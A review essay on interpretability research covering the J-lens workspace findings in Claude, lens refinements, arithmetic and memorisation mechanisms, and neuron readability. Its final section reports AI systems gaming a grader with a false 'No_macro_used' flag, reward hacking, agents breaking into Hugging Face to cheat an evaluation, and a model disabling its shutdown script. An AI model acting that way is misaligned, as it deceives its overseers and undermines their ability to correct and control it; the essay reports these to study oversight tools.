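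Someone reading the J-space could mistake what a model is imagining for what it has recognised. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But a probe for the real programming language, which used only the activations outside the J-space, barely moved, though it did move when the code really was Python. The model therefore represented the imagined language in the J-space while it continued to represent the real one outside it.

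If a model reasons with the same states that it uses to speak, training what it would say should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. In a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. The reviewer liked this experiment but thought many theories of how models work could have predicted the result.

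### One swap for many questions

A representation is of limited use as a workspace if only one process can read it. Gurnee and colleagues took several sentences about France, each calling for a fact such as its capital, language or continent. In each, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", and Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The processes that look up these facts must therefore read the country from the same representation, or at least from representations that the same swap can change.

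The full test had sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model ranked the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Results varied widely by subject. At normal strength, the model's answers followed the swap in 42 of 48 trials about countries but in none about numbers.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the workspace, or represent small numbers there in directions that don't match the words for them. Either would explain the failures, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The evidence for a general format is strong for countries but much weaker for concepts in general.

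### Layers, capacity and wiring

The J-space behaves like a workspace in only some of a model's layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it shows abstract concepts that persist from one word to the next. In the last few layers it shows the next token instead. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the brain preparing a movement.

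The first boundary might appear only because the J-lens works badly in early layers. To check, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…" and ended them with an artificial blend of two countries. They then compared the activation at the blended word with the activations for each country alone, which doesn't require the J-lens. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This resembles "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that neuroscientists have observed in people. However, activations outside the J-space also settled on one country slightly later, so the network may treat ambiguous input this way generally.

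About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance. One word can activate several related directions, so 25 active directions are not 25 separate thoughts. After the model had read just "shark", for example, the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-lens after the first few words, including words the model had not reached yet. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of those the model had read were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared almost immediately.

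If many parts of a model use the J-space, the weights should act differently on its directions than on others. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each feed-forward layer responds to a direction compared with random directions of the same size. The middle layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. They responded about as strongly to the directions that single neurons write as to random ones.

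Attention heads carry J-space contents from one text position to another. The researchers looked for heads that copy J-lens directions strongly without mixing them up, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. When they disabled these heads, Sonnet 4.5's rate of correctly reporting an implanted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Disabling the broadcast heads had much less effect on ordinary text, where the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

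J-space directions also connect much more strongly to the weights that determine what an attention head copies than to those that determine where it attends. This is expected of a format for sharing information, but it also means that the J-lens may miss much of the control state that directs attention, such as the pointers that Prakash and colleagues found in models processing stories about belief.

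### Tasks that bypass the workspace

Most of what a language model does seems not to need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with several different tasks, and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
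| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

(For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence.)

Results were similar for eight passages. All four tasks require information about the language, but the model uses the J-space representation of it only to name the language or infer something from it. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task, so a concept can be plainly visible there without affecting what the model is doing.

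In another experiment, a model's character count entered the J-space only when a question required it. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S", though it never wrote the number.

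The researchers also removed the J-space almost entirely. At each position they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, excluding those for words the model was likely to say next so that the deletion wouldn't just block its answer. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on two-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. On school maths problems, the model did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could reread the intermediate results it had written.

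Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", by analogy with what people do without deliberate thought. They also suggest defining automatic processing in a model as processing that is independent of the J-space, which makes it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the workspace. Predicting which tasks will need the workspace would be more useful, but they acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

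A model seems to rely on the J-space more when avoiding a word than when saying it. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France by mistake when asked for a different country.

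These results limit what someone can conclude from a J-lens reading that shows nothing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic with enough practice and not appear in the reading. They also used the J-lens to audit released models and models with implanted aims.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Anthropic also invited a commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark. They are most impressed that the workspace appeared during training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that brains and language models may have developed the same way of using information flexibly. As supporters of the theory, they have a stake in that conclusion, but they also suggested tests that could have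 gone against it. The experiment about avoiding "France" was based on one of those tests.

They describe considerable differences. The theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas J-space directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The figure of 25 looks much larger, but the list experiments suggest that the model holds only a few separate ideas at a time.

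The brain also keeps information in the workspace through recurrence, meaning loops in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A transformer has no such loops while it computes a token, so it can continue a line of thought beyond its last layer only by writing a token and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache think the sequence of layers and the loop of writing and reading may both partly make up for this. A model also has less need than a person to keep things in mind, because it can look up anything earlier in the text exactly.

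Gurnee and colleagues add that they haven't shown the rest of the model to be made of separate modules, like those the theory describes in the brain. Their experiments show that the task affects which states enter the J-space, but they haven't found the mechanism that selects them. This large gap means that people can read the workspace's contents better than they can explain how it works.

Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in a global workspace, so for them these results bear directly on machine consciousness. They still advise caution, because Claude has no body and keeps no lasting memory of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the same experiments do not show whether Claude feels anything. The review finds the analogy with the brain useful for making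 predictions but warns that it is easy to read too much into such parallels afterwards. It also considers the J-space important whether or not it resembles a global workspace, which seems right, since the spider experiment would be just as informative without any theory of consciousness.

### Replications and better lenses

The J-lens is easy enough to build that other people can test it. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built one for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts and reproduced several of the main experiments. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases that take several words in English, and they also found that phrases meaning "what does it mean?" appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous, such as a line that reads like ordinary prose until an unexpected line break suggests a song. When they steered the model away from these phrases, it became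 worse at working out what kind of text it was reading.

If this holds up, the J-lens can sometimes reveal which procedure a model is about to run. The results are preliminary, and steering can damage a model in other ways. The review otherwise describes the J-lens as a tool that finds variables but can't show how the model computes them. It recommends using the tool more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them. One reader of the review tested a J-lens on a small Qwen model trained to follow hints without admitting it. The lens detected this behaviour slightly better than a word-counting method, but not by the margin the reader had set in advance.

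A replication on GPT-2 failed. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all eleven layers tested. This is partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at predicting a model's output, which isn't its purpose. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task that should have favoured it. Too little text probably wasn't the reason, since the result hardly changed when the sample grew from 30 sequences to 150, and Gurnee and colleagues got good results with as few as ten. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a workspace, and nobody has established how large a model must be to develop one.

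An improved version of the tool poses the most serious challenge to part of the original account. *R-lens* describes a small change to how researchers calculate the Jacobians. Errors build up as the calculation works backwards through the layers, so the R-lens treats some quantities as constant on the way back, such as the number the model divides by when it rescales a vector. The model's computation stays the same.

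After the words "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 20. In some cases the J-lens missed a concept, such as "Italy" after "Verona". The R-lens's advantage was absent in the smallest models and tended to grow with size. In nearly every model, removing R-lens directions for the intermediate step in two-step questions also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions, so the R-lens directions seem closer to what these models use.

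Early layers therefore contain more than the J-lens suggested, at least in the open models tested. The boundary a third of the way through Claude may be partly an artifact of the J-lens, but probably not entirely, because the experiment with blended countries found a change at the same depth without using a lens. Some early R-lens readings are also just the current word or a close relative, such as "fifth" after "fourth", which a model could represent without sharing widely.

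Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced another version, the J++ lens. Some text positions produce very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average, so the J++ lens sorts activations into groups, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, mostly discarding the noisy ones. It also uses the R-lens correction and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they call this an early result.

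The J-lens has one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and a better average doesn't fix this. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix it with a template lens. They collected short passages that lead up to a chosen word and found how the model's activations there differ from those before other words. This let them replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations when it was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and its answer changed from Russian to German. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer before the model has worked out the steps.

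Even a lens that included every word would produce only a list. For the text about Anna and the cup, it might show "red", "blue" and "Anna" without showing which colour belongs to Anna's belief. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models organise the workspace's contents in a way that a list can't capture, but they haven't yet found it.

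## Whether there is one general reasoner or many special methods

Many kinds of reasoning in Claude seem to pass through the workspace, but the workspace only holds contents. Other machinery has to look up how many legs a spider has or multiply 21 by 2. If one compact procedure performed most of these operations, researchers who understood it would know something about how the model reasons on every subject. They might have to study thousands of methods if each kind of problem had its own, and they still might not know how the model would handle a new kind.

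### The case for studying machinery first

The argument for putting machinery first needs three things to be true:

1. A compact mechanism does the model's general reasoning.
2. Researchers can find this mechanism and understand it.
3. Understanding it tells them about thoughts the model hasn't had yet.

People who make this argument can accept that most of a network is too complicated to understand. A trained network is a circuit in the computer science sense, and theorists have found it extremely hard to prove what even small circuits can't do. There is also no reason to expect training to produce circuits that people can read. On this view, researchers should ignore most of the network and look only for the parts that draw inferences and make plans.

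A large network could still contain a compact mechanism. What training finds needn't work the way training does, by slow, blind search through a huge number of examples. A short program can also turn into a large circuit. If a program repeats ten lines a hundred times, an equivalent circuit may need a hundred copies of those lines because it can't loop. A transformer can't loop either while it computes a token. But the argument depends on being able to separate inference from knowledge, which training mixes together.

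In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism, which a mind either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares this to how some programming languages can express any computation and others can't, and a language doesn't need many features to be able to. People can likewise form concepts at any level, from particles to markets. Ruthenis thinks any capable agent needs this ability because the world is too big to fit in its mind, so it has to summarise the world in concepts it couldn't have known in advance.

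The analogy shows that some abilities are all or nothing, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is one of them. It also doesn't support a single mechanism. Two computers that can both run any program may have completely different designs, so two general minds could have little machinery in common.

Ruthenis doubted that language models had the general mechanism. Suppose a prompt states that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A model answers 2, though it has probably never seen that variable. Ruthenis suggested that training gave the model ready-made slots for a variable's name and value, with a module for solving equations above them, then a more general one for mathematics, and so on. On this account, the model can fill the slots but can't build new modules. The binding mechanisms in Llama look something like these slots.

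Ruthenis was writing about earlier models, so this is weak evidence about what current ones can do. The position is also hard to test, because Ruthenis would expect researchers to find many special methods in a language model. Ruthenis adds that a general mechanism might at first contribute so little that tools which ignored it would seem to work well, then fail when it took over. That could happen, but those tools would seem to work just as well on a model with no such mechanism.

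### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a compact mechanism, because children learn one method of addition that works for any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, but found a large collection of small rules. These models are now old and had to answer without writing out any steps.

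When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the final position. Small effects from feed-forward neurons in the second half of the model then add up to the answer. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

One neuron found in a model fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. If a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number that fits all three. The model can therefore get the right answer even if no neuron carries out the whole subtraction.

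Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate arithmetic. They matched 91% of those neurons to recognisable rules, then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, as expected if the rules work together.

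This is good evidence against a single arithmetic procedure in these models. However, Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as one token, so it can't easily work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits separately might work differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, so the finding isn't limited to the four models. But any of these models might use the schoolbook method if it could write out its steps.

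### A good method that loses

A model can also contain a reliable method and still give the wrong answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing brackets. All seven were always correct when the line needed one or two, but the four GPT-2 models never got the four-bracket lines right.

One attention head in CodeLlama-7B, a code-writing model, favoured the right number of brackets almost every time, better than the whole model's average of 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open, so it seems to follow something close to the actual rule.

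Most other parts of the model were much less general. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for just one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and only this one for all four. Many components raise the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. For example, a neuron that promotes three closing brackets also promotes four. The model adds up all these contributions, so many unreliable components can outweigh a reliable one.

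Rai and colleagues tested this by multiplying the output of the most reliable components by 1.1 to 2. Some models improved from 0% to about 100%, and the change also improved arithmetic by up to about 20%. The models therefore had usable methods that contributed too little to their answers.

The head in CodeLlama depends on earlier layers that the researchers deliberately didn't trace, so it isn't a complete bracket-matching mechanism. The bracket tests also used a single template with different numbers filled in. But the results make it risky to assume that a general mechanism determines what a model does just because the model has one.

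### Separating memory from reasoning

Even if a model reasons in many ways, it might reason with different weights from those that store memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate the two, at least partly, using the curvature of the loss. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction.

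Suppose some weights are useful only for reciting one poem. Nudging them would greatly increase the loss on that poem but hardly affect the loss on other texts, so their average curvature over a large collection of texts would be low. Weights that the model uses for many texts would have a higher average, because nudging them would raise the loss somewhat on almost every text.

To estimate this average, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model. For each feed-forward weight matrix W they studied, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at its output, which measure how changes in the output would affect the loss. They then found the main directions vⱼ in the activations and uᵢ in the gradients. These directions split the matrix into pieces:

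W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

average curvature of piece ij ≈ λᵢ μⱼ

Here μⱼ measures how strongly the activations use direction vⱼ, and λᵢ measures how strongly the gradients use direction uᵢ. The researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest until they had 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

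Before the edit, the model could exactly recite 99.9% of a set of passages it had memorised in training. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived much better:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
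| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit lowered the model's maths score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its score in the related subject of computer science barely changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original until it had to add 20, 80 and 160. The original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220. These results are what we'd expect if arithmetic depends on many narrow rules, although Merullo and colleagues can't rule out that it uses a more general method that is easily disrupted.

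These results partly support the machinery-first argument, since they suggest that logical reasoning relies on weights the model uses across many texts. But the weights that remained after the edit also handle grammar and everything else that texts have in common, and they could contain one compact method of reasoning or hundreds of separate ones. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it wasn't perfectly targeted.

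Memorised answers can also depend on general machinery. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add four-digit numbers but made 5% of the training answers wrong, for example giving 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The models at first answered these problems correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers, and only later learned the wrong ones.

The models still did the correct calculation after they had memorised the wrong answers. In the second-to-last layer, the first digit of the correct answer was the top candidate about half the time, compared with about a tenth for the memorised answer. In the last layer, the memorised answer almost always replaced the correct one.

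Du and colleagues got a similar result with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, a model has to work out that Drew is Adam's mentor and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. If it has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question, it shouldn't need any information about Drew. But removing that information from its activations made the memorised answer much less likely.

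This is consistent with the OLMo results, because a model can recite a poem without solving anything, whereas a memorised wrong sum looks like an ordinary sum until the model adjusts the answer. Deleting stored exceptions without damaging the general method could therefore be harder than deleting poems. But these models had only four or eight layers, and large ones may store exceptions differently.

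Some evidence also suggests that recall and reasoning use different attention heads. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) identified 239 heads in Qwen2.5-7B that favoured recall, 219 that favoured reasoning and 125 with mixed preferences. Disabling the components for recall reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the components for reasoning reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%.

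I would expect some division of this kind from the OLMo results, but they are weak evidence for it. The dataset had only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15% amounts to four or five answers. One "reasoning" question was which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe. The model could answer this from memory. The researchers also describe early layers as mainly for recall and late ones as mainly for reasoning, but two of the three layers that consistently favoured reasoning were layers 1 and 2.

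### Many diagrams of one mechanism

Even if a model has a compact mechanism, researchers could easily mistake it for several, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their automatic search starts with every connection between a model's components. It takes each connection in turn, replaces its signal with the signal from a scrambled text, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections are the circuit.

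The task was copying, which induction heads do. Each model received five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four levels of frequency and a mixture. They took three samples of each in five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

The models appeared to use much of the same machinery for rare and common words, even though their circuits looked different at each level of frequency and were larger for rarer words. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most levels of frequency recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even new samples of equally common words produced different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between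 samples can determine which ones the search deletes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. The Pythia models could still have differences at particular text positions or between features within a component, which the study didn't examine.

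This supports the idea of a general mechanism for copying, but it also makes published circuits harder to trust. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the components they selected, even connections the search deleted. This made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only the selected connections. The earlier finding that GPT-2's circuits for names and colours share 78% of their heads also came from comparing heads instead of connections, with one search for each task.

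The mechanism may not be easy to read either. In the largest Pythia model, the search kept about 2,100 connections (2.6% of the total) for a rule that takes one sentence to explain.

### Whether neurons are readable after all

These circuits might be easier to understand if their individual neurons had clear meanings. Most researchers had given up on this idea, partly because of neurons like the one that responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. He now thinks that neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

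A neuron in a language model can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what qualifies as one job.

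Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated until researchers see how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata thinks most neurons with several meanings develop this way, so researchers can study the network directly without training a sparse autoencoder to untangle it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published detailed measurements a month later. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. They reported that:

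- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict whether it would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
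- They could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is especially useful because it tests the descriptions on new text. The 95% figure is less impressive because a neuron for the *Titanic* probably has little to respond to in a random passage, and passages about other ships would be a harder test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where they looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

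The strongest criticism is about how many neurons a researcher would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

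inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's team left one block of neurons untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With that block included, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%. These are still small shares, so the criticism matters less for whether neurons have clear meanings than for whether anyone can turn those meanings into an explanation of the whole model.

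Several well-known researchers weren't persuaded that the outlook had changed much. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

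Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, that doesn't mean researchers can understand a general reasoner. A neuron for the *Titanic* helps them see what a model is representing or which facts it has stored, but not how it draws a conclusion. Neurons are also only in the feed-forward layers, while attention heads do much of the copying and binding. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons affect one another, which is closer to what the machinery-first argument needs. But neurons may be most useful for reading a model's contents. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

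### Predicting what a model will do next

An explanation of a mechanism is most valuable if it works on inputs nobody has tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It recommends testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

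Understanding a mechanism should be most useful for predicting a model's answer when everything needed for the answer is in the prompt. Someone who understands the copying circuit in Pythia can predict what the circuit will do with words no researcher has tried. But even here, stored knowledge has some influence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Niu and others that models copy rare words less reliably, although the copying rule is the same for every word.

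Stored knowledge matters much more when the prompt leaves out information needed for the answer. In OLMo, the edit that left logical reasoning mostly intact reduced accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives by 78%, but accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little. A researcher who understood how the model looks up facts would still need to know what it had stored to predict its answer about a particular company.

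Exceptions are even harder to predict. Someone who understood how the models in *Reason to Rote* add would correctly predict the answer for almost every pair of numbers. But they would expect 3012 + 2473 to give 5485, and they would have no reason to expect the actual output, 7143, unless they tested that pair or found the exception in the weights. Developers would have the same problem with a model that behaved well in general but had learned to do something harmful after one rare phrase.

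Knowing a mechanism in detail may not be enough to predict ordinary mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more of Llama's rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, although they had expected that it might fail when too few applied. The rules' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model failed, but someone would have to add up the contributions of many neurons to see this, and could have just run the model instead.

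Researchers may be better able to predict whether a model's method will generalise than to predict its particular answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun, which found that models generalise better on tasks where their circuits stay stable across inputs. Their own results suggest that researchers should measure this stability by what the circuits do, because circuits that look different can do the same thing.

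A single general reasoner would make a model's behavior easier to predict, but researchers would still need to read the model's particular thoughts. In Ruthenis's account, the general mechanism can pursue any objective but must be given one each time it runs, and it draws on whatever the mind knows about the world. A researcher who understood the mechanism completely could work out what a model would do with a certain goal and certain beliefs, but would still have to find out what those were.

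## Reading thoughts without understanding the machine

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers examined a training run in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and set the variable "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Nothing it wrote explained why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the model's activations into sentences, which described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

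An investigator can learn more about a particular run from a correct reading of the model's thoughts than from a complete description of how the model reasons in general. This is why many researchers now want to study the content of those thoughts first.

### Why start with content

The argument starts from what people who oversee AI need to know about a particular occasion, such as whether the model realised its answer was false, suspected a test or meant to hide something. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put a lot of effort into investigating incidents, such as Claude and other AI systems directing cyber exploits at real people and trying to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

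This premise seems right for explaining what a model has already done, but it is weaker for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Like the wrong sums in *Reason to Rote*, a harmful behavior can be stored in the weights without appearing in the model's thoughts until something triggers it.

The argument also depends on the contents being readable with today's tools. The J-lens reads single words from a model's activations, and simple probes can look for one property with very little compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the trainers didn't intend), and the company built probes that detect it in real time. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

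But a researcher can read something from a model without learning what the model does with it. In the experiments on Claude's workspace, "Spanish" was equally visible whether or not the model was using it for the task. This premise is therefore true if "readable" means that researchers can recover the information, but only sometimes true if it means they can tell how the model uses it.

Finally, the argument assumes that a full account of the machinery won't arrive in time. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work, once hoped for such an account. Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, so his pessimism also applies to reading particular thoughts, at least if people want readings they can fully trust.

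Cammarata disagrees about the machinery and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He also expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale no human team could. If so, the slow progress of the past decade is a poor guide to the next few years. Researchers already have partial accounts of copying, binding and picking items out of a list, so the premise can hold only for a *full* account. I think it is still likely to hold there, because understanding single neurons falls far short of explaining how thousands of them work together.

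### Less of the reasoning is in the text

Until recently, the easiest way to read a model's thoughts was to read what it wrote before answering. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. Its instructions included a warning that the computer would shut it down if it asked for another problem before finishing them all. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when it was explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

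This looked like self-preservation. But its written reasoning suggested that it was just confused about whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't have to look at a single activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

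That investigation would have been much harder if Gemini had made its decision without writing down the reasons. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is one example, and according to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, so it will probably keep growing as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in December.

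The institute had warned about this earlier in the year in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. The paper divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. People currently rely on a model's written reasoning for all three, and reading activations is one of the few possible replacements.

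### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions. They judged their progress mainly by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild activations from a few entries. Nanda and colleagues now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how much a slightly lower error mattered. For example, they had predicted that probes built from dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but in most tests they didn't.

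The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and looks for a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that would show whether they were making progress. For example, they might train a model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

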